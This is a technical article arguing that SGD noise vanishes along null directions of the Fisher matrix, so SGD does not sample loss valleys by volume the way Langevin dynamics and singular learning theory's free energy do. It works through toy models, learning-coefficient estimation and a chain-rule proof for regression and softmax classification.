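# Absence of SGD diffusion along null directions of a degenerate Fisher matrix

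## SGD noise, Langevin noise and flat directions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard algorithm for training neural networks. It takes many small steps downhill on a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data. Each step estimates the downhill direction from a few randomly chosen data points instead of the whole data set. The estimate is therefore noisy, and two runs from the same starting point usually end at different parameters. In a large network, the parameters that fit the data equally well typically form connected valleys with flat floors rather than isolated points, so a theory of training has to explain where in such a valley a run ends.

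A common approach treats SGD noise as thermal noise, as in Langevin dynamics. This model from statistical physics is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Given enough time, it explores a whole valley of the loss and spends more time in regions with more volume. A Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after updating on the data, also favours these regions. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to quantify this preference in models with flat valleys. If SGD behaved like Langevin dynamics, the theory would apply almost directly to trained networks.

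The argument against treating SGD as Langevin dynamics is that SGD has no noise along the floor of a valley in the loss. SGD's randomness comes only from the choice of data points, and each data point can move the parameters only in directions that change the model's prediction for it. Predictions stay the same along the valley floor, so no data point moves the parameters that way. Equivalently, the noise covariance is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, and the direction of the valley is a null direction of that matrix. SGD therefore does not diffuse along the valley as Langevin dynamics does, and it does not sample the valley's volume. Quantities that count this volume as entropy, such as the Bayesian free energy, need not describe where SGD ends up.

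The closest existing statement of the argument is *degeneracies are sticky for sgd*, a post on the Alignment Forum about models with one or two parameters. The general gap between singular learning theory and SGD is widely acknowledged. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly for stochastic gradient descent".

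### The loss, its gradients and three matrices

Let w be the vector of a model's parameters, and let p(y | x, w) be the probability that the model assigns to a target y given an input x. The loss on one data point is the negative log-likelihood

ℓ(w; x, y) = −log p(y | x, w),

and L(w) is its average over the data. For regression with Gaussian errors of unit variance, ℓ is half the squared error plus a constant. For classification it is the familiar cross-entropy loss. The per-sample gradient ∇ℓ(w; x, y) is the gradient of the loss on one data point. SGD averages B of these at each step:

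w_{k+1} = w_k − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(w_k; x_i, y_i).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and B is the batch size. The averaged gradient equals ∇L plus an error of mean zero, and this error is the SGD noise. Its size depends on how much the per-sample gradients disagree, which the noise covariance measures:

C(w) = E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] − ∇L ∇Lᵀ.

Averaging B independent draws divides the covariance by B, so one SGD gradient has covariance C/B. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, derive the exact covariance for a finite training set of n points, which is C/B when sampling with replacement and C/B times (n − B)/(n − 1) when sampling without replacement. The extra factor is close to 1 for small batches and 0 when the batch is the whole data set. They also write the noise as a matrix whose columns are the per-sample gradients, multiplied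 by a random vector of sampling weights. SGD noise therefore always lies in the span of the per-sample gradients, whatever its distribution.

The Fisher matrix F resembles C, with one difference in where the targets come from:

F(w) = E[∇log p(y | x, w) ∇log p(y | x, w)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model itself.

In C the targets come from the data. The third matrix is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss. H is related to F because F equals the expected second derivative of −log p when the model generates the targets. This standard identity follows from differentiating twice the condition that probabilities integrate to 1 at every w; *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) sets out the calculation. If the model's distribution matches that of the data, the two ways of drawing targets agree, the average gradient is zero, and C = F = H.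 Otherwise the three matrices can differ.

A null direction of the Fisher matrix F is a vector z with Fz = 0. A small move along it changes no prediction to first order. A valley is a connected set of parameters with the same minimal loss; directions along it are tangent and directions across it are transverse. Null directions are defined by the predictions and valleys by the loss, but when the model can represent the true distribution, minimal loss fixes the predictions, so they are constant along the valley and its tangent directions are null. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes this as the Fisher metric losing rank along the set of parameters that fit exactly.

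Neural networks have such valleys because different weights can produce the same function. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, attribute the connected valleys of large networks to symmetries of this sort, and connect them with the dense cluster of zero eigenvalues in the Hessian.

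### Two equations of motion

For small learning rates a stochastic differential equation approximates SGD. Let each step take time η, so that k steps take t = ηk. The noise in one step displaces w by a random vector with covariance η²C/B. Brownian motion accumulates variance in proportion to time, and a covariance of (η/B)C per unit of time gives the same displacement over one step. With W_t for standard Brownian motion, SGD becomes

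dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^(1/2) dW_t.

The first term is the drift, or systematic motion, and the second produces diffusion, or random spreading. Near a minimum w*, ∇L(w) is approximately H(w − w*). Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* that, at finite η, the equation omits a further diffusion term proportional to the square of the average gradient. This term is zero on a valley floor because the average gradient is zero there.

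Langevin dynamics has the same drift with different noise:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dW_t.

The constant T is the temperature. In a bounded region, this process converges to the Gibbs density, which is proportional to exp(−L/T). Under a flat prior, this density is also a tempered posterior, which is a Bayesian posterior with its log-likelihood multiplied by a constant. With n data points, the ordinary posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), so its temperature is 1/n.

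The usual formula for the temperature of SGD near a minimum is T = η/(2B). With this T, the noise term of SGD at a minimum where C = H is √(2T) H^(1/2) dW_t, so the SGD and Langevin equations differ only by the factor H^(1/2). Their noise is equally strong along a direction with curvature 1, but along a direction with curvature 0, SGD noise disappears while Langevin noise keeps its full strength. Changing T cannot remove this difference because it rescales the noise in all directions by the same factor.

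Work that identifies SGD with Bayesian sampling has to deal with this factor. The standard reference, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017), allows a general noise covariance but assumes that it is constant near the optimum and that the Hessian is positive definite. The second assumption excludes valleys, which have a direction of zero curvature. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) goes further and describes SGD as formally a Gibbs sampler, in a theory about degenerate minima. Huang and Deng give a stricter condition for a Gibbs density. The noise would have to be isotropic and independent of the parameters, and SGD noise is neither.

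Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses minibatch gradients, as SGD does, and adds isotropic Gaussian noise at every step. It can therefore diffuse along a valley even where the minibatch noise is zero, so results about SGLD do not carry over to plain SGD without further argument.

### A valley with two parameters

A small regression problem makes the difference concrete. The inputs x and the targets y are independent standard normal variables, so x contains no information about y and the best prediction is always 0. *degeneracies are sticky for sgd* uses the same data. The model has two parameters, u and v, and predicts

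√(1 + v²) · u · x,

with Gaussian errors of unit variance. Averaging half the squared error over the data gives ½ + ½(1 + v²)u², up to the constant in the log-likelihood. The excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, is therefore

½(1 + v²)u².

The loss is zero exactly when u = 0, so the valley is the line u = 0, with v the coordinate along it and u the coordinate across it. The walls are steeper far from the origin, with a transverse curvature of 1 at v = 0 and 10 at v = 3.

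At a point on the valley floor the model predicts 0 for every input, and the per-sample gradient for the data point (x, y) is

∇ℓ = (−√(1 + v²) · x · y, 0).

The first component varies from one data point to the next and has variance 1 + v², because the average of x²y² is 1. The second component is zero for every data point. Computing the other two matrices gives the same result, since the true distribution is the one that the model represents at u = 0:

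C = F = H = diag(1 + v², 0).

The v direction is a null direction at every point of the valley, because changing v while u = 0 changes no prediction.

A straight variant of the model predicts u · x and ignores v. Its excess loss is ½u², and its valley is again the line u = 0, where C = F = H = diag(1, 0). This valley has the same width everywhere. SGD never changes v, because the loss does not depend on it. Langevin dynamics still adds noise to v, so v performs a random walk.

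The numerical examples use η = 0.01 and B = 10, which gives T = 0.0005, the temperature of an ordinary posterior on 2,000 data points. At u = v = 0, one SGD step moves u by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01 · √(1/10), or about 0.0032. Langevin dynamics over the same time moves u by a random amount with standard deviation √(2 · 0.0005 · 0.01), also about 0.0032. The two processes are therefore equally noisy across the valley at this point. Along the valley, Langevin noise still has a standard deviation of about 0.0032, while SGD noise is exactly 0.

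The example has irreducible loss because no model can predict these targets. This matters because a model that fitted each sample exactly would have zero per-sample gradients, and so no SGD noise in any direction.

### The argument in premises

With these definitions the argument takes five steps.

1. Near a minimum the noise of SGD has the shape of the Fisher matrix: its covariance C/B is approximately F/B.
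2. The noise vanishes along null directions: if Fz = 0, then zᵀCz = 0.
3. The tangent directions of a valley are null directions, so SGD does not diffuse along the valley.
4. Without that diffusion, SGD does not sample the parts of a valley in proportion to their volume.
5. The free energy ranks solutions by fit and by volume, so it need not rank them by how likely SGD is to end there.

The noise covariance has the Fisher shape exactly in the example and approximately elsewhere. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) tested the approximation on a three-layer network and the MNIST images of handwritten digits by comparing the entries of the noise covariance with those of H/B. It found correlations of up to 0.999 in pretrained networks. Its plots show Hessian entries between 0.0001 and 0.5, so the comparison includes gently curved directions but not exactly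 flat ones. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) argues that with cross-entropy loss the approximation fails at any finite-weight solution that training reaches in practice.

The objection weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the rest of the argument requires only that a null direction of F is also a null direction of C. This holds when the per-sample gradients have no component along that direction. C and F do not have to be proportional, or even close in size. For example, a network could have noise several times stronger than F along its steep directions and still have none along the valley.

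Zero noise along the valley floor does not strictly imply zero diffusion, because SGD does not stay exactly on the floor. Its transverse noise keeps pushing it up the walls, where the per-sample gradients have a small component along the valley. In the example at u = 0.02 and v = 1, that component is a hundredth of the transverse one. Xie and colleagues call diffusion along strictly flat paths "ignorable", which is a better description than zero. SGD can also drift along the valley without diffusing. Off the floor, the average gradient in the example has a component u²v along the valley, and following it downhill slowly brings v towards 0, where the valley is widest.

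The effect of isotropic noise in a valley is clearer. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies low-temperature Langevin dynamics on a set of zero loss and derives a candidate for the limiting motion. This motion tends towards the parts of the set around which the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks most slowly as the loss tolerance goes to zero. The exponent of this shrinkage is the learning coefficient λ of singular learning theory. Larsson adds that the method does not immediately extend to noise whose covariance is the Hessian, which is the case closest to SGD. The derivation therefore links volume to dynamics for isotropic noise, but the argument that SGD does not diffuse along null directions implies that this link does not hold for SGD. A sceptical LessWrong post, *my impression of singular learning theory*, makes the same objection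 more generally, seeing no mechanism that would attract SGD to the singular points where volume concentrates.

SGD need not favour the same solutions as the free energy, but it may still do so for a different reason. The drift in the example is one such reason, since it leads to the widest part of the valley. The premises rule out inferring that SGD prefers a region from the region's large volume when the only support for that inference is that SGD noise explores the valley as thermal noise would.

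## What the free energy and the learning coefficient count

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data after averaging over its parameters. A region of parameter space contributes more to this average if its parameters fit the data better or if it is larger. Singular learning theory describes this size with the learning coefficient λ, an exponent derived from the volume of low-loss parameters.

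### The volume of low-loss parameters

Let K(w) = L(w) − L_min be the excess loss, and restrict the parameters to a bounded region. The sublevel volume V(ε) is the volume of the part of this region where K(w) ≤ ε. At an ordinary minimum, all d curvatures are positive, so the low-loss parameters fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). The constant of proportionality contains |det H|^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian of the loss (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). In a valley, at least one curvature is zero, so det H = 0 and the formula fails.

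The general law covers both cases. If the loss is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point, then as ε goes to 0

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) derives the law from a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka. The theorem gives coordinates in which K is locally a product of even powers, z₁^(2k₁) · z₂^(2k₂) and so on, and the change of coordinates multiplies the volume element by powers |z_j|^(h_j). Each coordinate z_j that appears in K then has the shrinkage rate (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest rate is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point.

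In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply the same definition to a small ball around a chosen minimum w*, which gives the local learning coefficient λ(w*). They also interpret λ as approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss set each time the tolerance is halved, when m = 1 and the tolerance is already small. A small λ therefore means that the low-loss set shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases.

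### From volume to free energy

With a flat prior, and with the average loss standing in for the loss on the actual sample, the marginal likelihood of n data points is proportional to

∫ exp(−nL(w)) dw = exp(−n·L_min) · ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw.

The second integral depends on the parameters only through their excess loss, so one can group them by that loss. The volume with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is dV(ε). Integrating by parts and substituting t = nε gives

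∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · V(t/n) dt.

The factor exp(−t) makes values of t much larger than 1 negligible, so only excess losses of about 1/n matter. Inserting the volume law gives c · Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1) to leading order, where the gamma function Γ contributes a constant. Minus the logarithm of the whole expression is the free energy:

F = n·L_min + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

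A real posterior uses the sample loss, which fluctuates around the average loss. Watanabe shows that the fluctuation in nK is of order √(nK), so it is of order 1 where nK is. It therefore does not change the two logarithmic terms, but it turns the constant into a bounded random quantity. The first term then contains the sample loss at an optimal parameter. The proof requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to be at most a constant times K, which holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution.

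The two logarithmic terms together equal −log V(1/n), up to a constant. In statistical physics, the logarithm of the volume of accessible states is an entropy, and free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. Multiplying that free energy by n, the inverse temperature of the posterior, gives the expression above, with n·L_min as the energy term and log V(1/n) as the entropy. The entropy counts every parameter in the region whose excess loss is within about 1/n, wherever it lies. For example, doubling the length of a straight valley doubles V and lowers F by log 2, or about 0.69, although no parameter fits the data any better.

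### Quadratic, flat and singular directions

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the terms' learning coefficients add. Each quadratic direction contributes ½, and an exactly flat direction contributes 0 because it only multiplies V(ε) by a constant, its length. The table compares five excess losses on the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1. The last column gives the width of the low-loss region across the line u = 0 at each position v along it, up to a constant factor.

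| Excess loss K | V(ε) for small ε | λ | m | Width across u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(u² + v²) | 2πε | 1 | 1 | no valley |
| ½u² | 5.66 ε^½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ½(1 + v²)u² | 4.99 ε^½ | ½ | 1 | (1 + v²)^(−½) |
| u²v² | 2 ε^½ log(1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 1/\|v\| |
| u²v⁴ | 8 ε^¼ | ¼ | 1 | 1/v² |

The difference between a quadratic direction and a flat one is large even for modest n. With n = 2,000, the integral of exp(−nK) is about 0.0031 for the bowl ½(u² + v²) and 0.56 for the straight valley ½u² with |v| ≤ 5. If one model contained both, with the same minimal loss, the posterior would place about 178 times as much probability in the valley as in the bowl. Their free energies differ by 5.2, of which 3.8 comes from ½ log n and the rest from the valley's length and other constants.

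In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the excess loss ½(1 + v²)u² stays within ε at a given v when |u| ≤ √(2ε/(1 + v²)). Each stretch of valley therefore carries weight proportional to (1 + v²)^(−½), and integrating over v gives V(ε) proportional to ε^½. The valley is widest at v = 0, but the narrower parts hold most of the weight because they cover more of its length. On |v| ≤ 5, about 62% of the weight is beyond |v| = 1, compared with 80% in the straight valley.

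The learning coefficient is ½ at every point of the valley, so it does not reflect this narrowing. The varying width affects only the constant c. The stretch from v = 0 to v = 1 has about four times the weight of the one from v = 4 to v = 5, so its free energy is lower by 1.4, a gap that does not change as n grows.

The narrowing also depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing u with u′ = √(1 + v²) · u turns the loss into ½u′², the loss of the straight valley. A prior that is flat in u′ and v spreads its weight evenly along this valley, so the share beyond |v| = 1 is 80% again. The learning coefficient is ½ in both coordinate systems. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters it, because such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants and does not affect the exponent.

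λ can change along a valley only where the loss has a singularity. With excess loss u²v⁴, the low-loss region around the line u = 0 has |u| ≤ √ε/v². The integral of 1/v² diverges near v = 0, so the weight concentrates at the origin. The boundary of the square limits the width, and when |v| is below ε^¼, the region includes every u between −1 and 1. Adding this central strip to the rest of the region gives a total volume V(ε) = 8ε^¼ − 4ε^½. The local learning coefficient is ½ on the line u = 0 away from the origin and falls to ¼ at the origin, where the line meets a second valley, v = 0, with quartic walls.

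This concentration strengthens with more data, unlike the uneven weighting in the two-parameter example. The half of the square with |v| > ½ contains only 8% of the low-loss volume at ε = 1/2,000, and 1.3% at ε = 1/2,000,000. The loss u²v² is a borderline case because the width of its low-loss region grows as 1/|v|, whose integral diverges only logarithmically. The crossing at the origin therefore raises m from 1 to 2 but leaves λ at ½.

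Larsson uses Hironaka's coordinates to derive such weights along the zero set of any real-analytic loss. In those coordinates, points where a weight grows too fast to integrate have a lower λ, or the same λ and a higher m. Finding the coordinates is hard in general. For polynomial losses with two parameters, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the local learning coefficient exactly in a bounded number of steps.

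### Geometry, posterior and training

Discussions of the learning coefficient λ often conflate three claims: that λ describes the geometry of the loss, that the Bayesian posterior weights regions by λ, and that a training algorithm does too. The argument about null directions is an objection only to the claim about training.

The geometric claim is true by definition. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) introduces λ as an invariant of a basin's volume, separately from its use in statistics. λ describes a particular parametrization and need not agree with other notions of simplicity. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter regression model, w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), in which f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the learning coefficient is ½. If they come from f₂, it is 1/16, because moving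 w slightly away from 0 barely changes the function, so the model has far more volume near the lookup table.

The claim about the posterior is a theorem under Watanabe's conditions. The expansion can be applied to two regions separately, and the posterior favours the region with the lower free energy. If the minimal losses are equal and the learning coefficients differ by Δλ, the odds in favour of the region with the lower coefficient grow as n^Δλ, apart from logarithmic factors. *Patterning* (2026) follows Watanabe in calling this preference "internal model selection".

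If two regions have different losses, the amount of data determines which has more posterior mass. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher and its learning coefficient is 10 lower. Ignoring constants, this region has more posterior mass until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 data points, after which the region with the lower loss has more.

The same coefficient also governs generalization, which is part of the theory's appeal. If the model can represent the true distribution, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected loss on new data about λ/n higher than that of the true distribution. If SGD also preferred low λ, this result might help explain why trained networks generalize. But the formula applies to averaged predictions, and ordinary training produces a single parameter vector, so a preference for low λ would not by itself make the formula apply.

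Lau and colleagues suspect that λ influences which solutions SGD tends to reach, as it does in Bayesian learning. Larsson cites growing empirical evidence that SGD is biased toward singular solutions.

In one such experiment, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one setting at a time and repeating each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all went with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so differences in fit to the training data do not explain the pattern.

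These results show that the settings of SGD influence the degeneracy of the solution it finds, but they do not identify the cause. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch raises the nominal temperature η/(2B), as the thermal account requires, but it also strengthens the noise across a valley, and with it the drift towards flatter regions. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that measures how the parameters move.

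### Estimating the local coefficient with Langevin noise

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a typical nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it by sampling from a tempered posterior. This posterior has density proportional to exp(−nβK), where β is the inverse temperature. By the volume law with m = 1, t = nβK has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) · exp(−t), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ. The average excess loss multiplied by nβ therefore gives λ. Furman and Lau note that, in physical terms, λ is the specific heat of the system at low temperature.

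With losses measured on the sample, the estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where L_n is the average loss on n data points and E is the average over the tempered posterior near w*. The choice of β comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which proves that at this temperature the average of n·L_n has the same leading terms as the free energy. The estimate therefore requires no knowledge of the true distribution. For 2,000 data points the sampling temperature, log n/n, is about 0.0038, or 7.6 times that of the ordinary posterior.

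The sampler is SGLD with an additional pull towards w*. Writing s for its step size and γ for the strength of the pull, each step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (s/2) · [nβ · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(w_t; x_i, y_i) + γ(w_t − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance s in every direction.

The injected noise has variance s, while the minibatch noise has a covariance proportional to s², so the injected noise dominates when steps are small. The ResNet18 experiments used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 2,048 and 50,000 training images. With these values, the injected noise is stronger in every direction where the noise covariance C is below about 1,900.

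The estimator thus relies on isotropic noise, and SGD's anisotropic noise could not replace it. In the two-parameter example, with v held fixed, isotropic noise at temperature T gives u a variance of T/(1 + v²). The mean excess loss is then T/2 at every v, and dividing by T gives the correct coefficient of ½. SGD noise at the same nominal temperature gives u a variance of T at every v, so the mean excess loss is (1 + v²)T/2. Dividing by T gives ½ at v = 0 but 5 at v = 3, so the result depends on the curvature of the walls and does not measure the learning coefficient.

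Used in this way, SGLD starts from a parameter that training has already produced and measures the loss surface around it, so its use does not assume that training resembles SGLD. The result would be the same if another algorithm had found that parameter or if someone had constructed it by hand. A low estimate is therefore evidence that a solution is degenerate, but not that training found it by sampling volume.

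The main test case for the accuracy of the estimates is deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. Miki Aoyagi derived exact learning coefficients for these networks in 2024, and Lau and colleagues closely recovered the known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. On a small network of rectified linear units, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower Langevin sampler that uses the full data set at each step. Their results agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points.

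No theorem guarantees this success. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD do not apply to deep linear networks with more than one layer, because the gradient of the loss grows too quickly. In their tests, SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. At those minima, many runs diverged at the step sizes that brought the average error close to zero. Variants that adapt the step size to each parameter worked over a wider range of settings. They rescale the injected noise but keep it above zero in every direction.

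Sampler calibration also matters in small nonlinear networks. For one such network, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a learning coefficient estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 after tuning the sampler, but 157 ± 57 with settings taken from another network. Restricting the sampler to a single inactive unit gave a negative value, which a true learning coefficient cannot be. Lau and colleagues attribute negative estimates to chains that move from w* into a region of lower loss, and recommend smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards w*.

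## Why sampling noise is zero along a null direction

The argument about SGD requires that per-sample gradients have no component along a null direction of the Fisher matrix. This follows from the chain rule for the two most common kinds of model, regression with Gaussian errors and classification with a softmax output.

### The proof for regression and classification

Let f(x, w) be the vector of outputs that a network computes from an input x. In regression, f is the predicted mean of the target. In classification, f contains one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, so that a small step z changes the outputs by J(x)z. The per-sample gradient is then

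∇ℓ = J(x)ᵀ r,

where the residual r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For regression r = f − y. For classification r = p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. The label y affects the gradient only through r.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the Fisher matrix in the same terms:

F = E[J(x)ᵀ A(x) J(x)].

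Here A(x) is the Fisher matrix of the predicted distribution with respect to the outputs. With Gaussian errors of unit variance, A is the identity. With softmax outputs, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and for any change d in the scores, dᵀAd is the variance of the entry d_y when y is drawn from p. This variance is zero only if all entries of d are equal, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So in both models, dᵀAd is zero exactly when d leaves the prediction unchanged, and positive otherwise.

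Now suppose that z is a null direction, so that

zᵀFz = E[(J(x)z)ᵀ A(x) (J(x)z)] = 0.

The quantity inside the average is never negative, so it must be zero for almost every input. In regression this means J(x)z = 0. In classification it means that all entries of J(x)z equal a single number c(x). The component of the per-sample gradient along z is

zᵀ∇ℓ = (J(x)z)ᵀ r.

In regression, the inner product of an example's gradient with z is zero because J(x)z is zero. In classification, it is c(x) times the sum of the entries of r, which is zero because the entries of p and of e_y both sum to 1. Both results hold for every label. The average gradient over a batch therefore has no component along z either, so an SGD step at this point is exactly perpendicular to z at any batch size.

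For example, suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is observed, r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A parameter change that raises all three scores equally has a gradient component of −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0. A change that raises only the first score has a component of −0.3 when the first class occurs and 0.7 otherwise. Its Fisher information is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, so SGD has noise along it.

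Every draw of the noise is zero along z, so the proof holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Wu and colleagues cite tests in which SGD noise looked Gaussian only early in training and with batches above 256, and some researchers model it as heavy-tailed.

The proof also makes no assumption about the true distribution of the labels, so it holds even if the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter reproduces that distribution. It does not require C to be proportional to F either. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) shows that proportionality can fail when estimating the mean of a random vector by least squares. In that example, F and H are both the identity, while C is the covariance matrix of the data, however large the sample. Some theories still make a stronger assumption. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias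 of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), for instance, assumes that the Fisher matrix is the covariance of the gradient noise.

The converse does not hold, because sampling noise can also be zero along a direction that is not a null direction of F. In an example from Martens, a model with one parameter w predicts w for a single data point whose target is 0. The Fisher information is 1, but every minibatch contains the same data point, so SGD has no noise at any w.

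### Training inputs and the population

F can be averaged over the whole population of inputs or over the training inputs alone, and Martens notes that the literature uses both. When SGD reuses a fixed training set, all its noise comes from the training inputs, so the relevant Fisher matrix is computed on them. A direction that is null on the population is null on a random training set with probability 1. The converse often fails, because a parameter change can leave every training prediction unchanged and still alter predictions for new inputs.

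Large networks have many such directions. The rank of F on n training inputs is at most n times the rank of A, and A has rank 9 for a classifier with ten classes. With 1,000 training images and a million parameters, F has rank at most 9,000, so at least 991,000 independent directions are null at any given point. These directions change as the parameters move in a nonlinear network, but they are fixed in linear regression. For example, if the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), SGD never changes the third weight, although that weight affects the prediction for (0, 0, 1).

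In a single pass over fresh data, the population matrix determines the sampling noise. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) analyses this case separately from repeated use of a finite data set. Its formula implies that, at the true parameter of a correctly specified model, the noise variance along a unit vector z is zᵀFz/B, where F is the Fisher matrix and B is the batch size. The noise is therefore smallest along the flattest directions of F. This contradicts the paper's explanation for the success of small batches, which says that the noise concentrates along statistically flat directions.

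### Flat loss without constant predictions

A flat direction of the loss is not always a null direction of the Fisher matrix. For squared error and for cross-entropy with softmax outputs, the decomposition in Martens gives

H = F + E[Σ_j r_j ∇²f_j].

The extra term is the curvature of each output f_j, weighted by its residual. It disappears if the residuals average to zero at every input, as they do when the predictions match the true distribution. F then equals H, and *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) used this equality at the true parameter to justify treating C and H as approximately equal. Trained classifiers do not meet this condition exactly. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* points out that each training input has a fixed label, so a match would require probability 1 on every observed label, which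 a softmax classifier reaches only with infinite weights.

When the extra term is not zero, it can cancel F completely. Consider a model with one parameter w, no input, and two outputs,

f(w) = (cos w, sin w),

which describe a point on the unit circle. Let the targets y be two-dimensional standard normal vectors. Half the average squared distance from y to any point on the circle is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5, so the loss is the same at every w. The per-sample gradient is

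dℓ/dw = y₁ sin w − y₂ cos w,

which has mean 0 and variance sin²w + cos²w = 1. Hence C = 1 and F = 1, but H = 0. In the decomposition, the Fisher term contributes 1 and the curvature of the circle contributes −1.

SGD therefore performs a random walk on this flat set. With η = 0.01 and B = 10, each step moves w by a random amount with standard deviation 0.0032, and the total displacement after 100,000 steps has standard deviation 1 radian. Langevin dynamics at T = η/(2B) moves in the same way. The thermal account of SGD is correct here because the predictions change along the flat set even though the average loss does not. The loss on each data point varies around the circle, and these variations cancel only when averaged over the data.

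The cancellation is not exact on a finite training set. With 2,000 targets, the sample mean typically lies about 0.028 from the centre of the circle, so the training loss slopes gently down towards the point on the circle nearest the sample mean. The noise variance stays close to 1 at every w, and SGD with these settings settles into nearly the same distribution as the ordinary posterior. The population loss is exactly flat only when the true mean of the targets is (0, 0). If the true mean were (0.1, 0), the loss would be 1.505 − 0.1 cos w, which has a single minimum.

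In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (2010), Watanabe uses a close relative of this example to show how misspecification can break the usual Bayesian learning curves. The data are again two-dimensional standard normal vectors, and the model's mean is (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), which stays close to the unit circle when a is small. Up to a constant, the loss is ½(a⁴ + 1), so its Hessian at a = 0 is zero. But the divergence between the predictions at 0 and at a grows as a²/2, which corresponds to a Fisher information of 1. The excess loss in this model shrinks as n^(−2/3) instead of the usual 1/n.

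The distinction also affects methods that remove redundant directions before analysing the noise. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman project the covariance onto the directions in which H is nonzero, and for likelihood losses they treat these as equivalent to the directions in which F is nonzero. The two sets agree in a correctly specified model, but on the circle, projecting with H would discard all the noise.

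A direction can also be Fisher-null without being flat. Take the prediction abx, with parameters a and b, where the input x is standard normal and the target is x itself. The per-sample gradient is r·x·(b, a), which is zero for every data point at a = b = 0. F and C are both zero there, but H has curvatures of 1 and −1, because the loss rises if a and b move away from 0 with opposite signs and falls if they move with the same sign. SGD started exactly at this saddle never leaves it. The extra term in H also matters in networks of rectified linear units. If an active unit has output abx, its second derivative with respect to a and b is x. Martens overlooks such second derivatives between layers when he remarks that these networks have no extra term wherever the Hessian exists.

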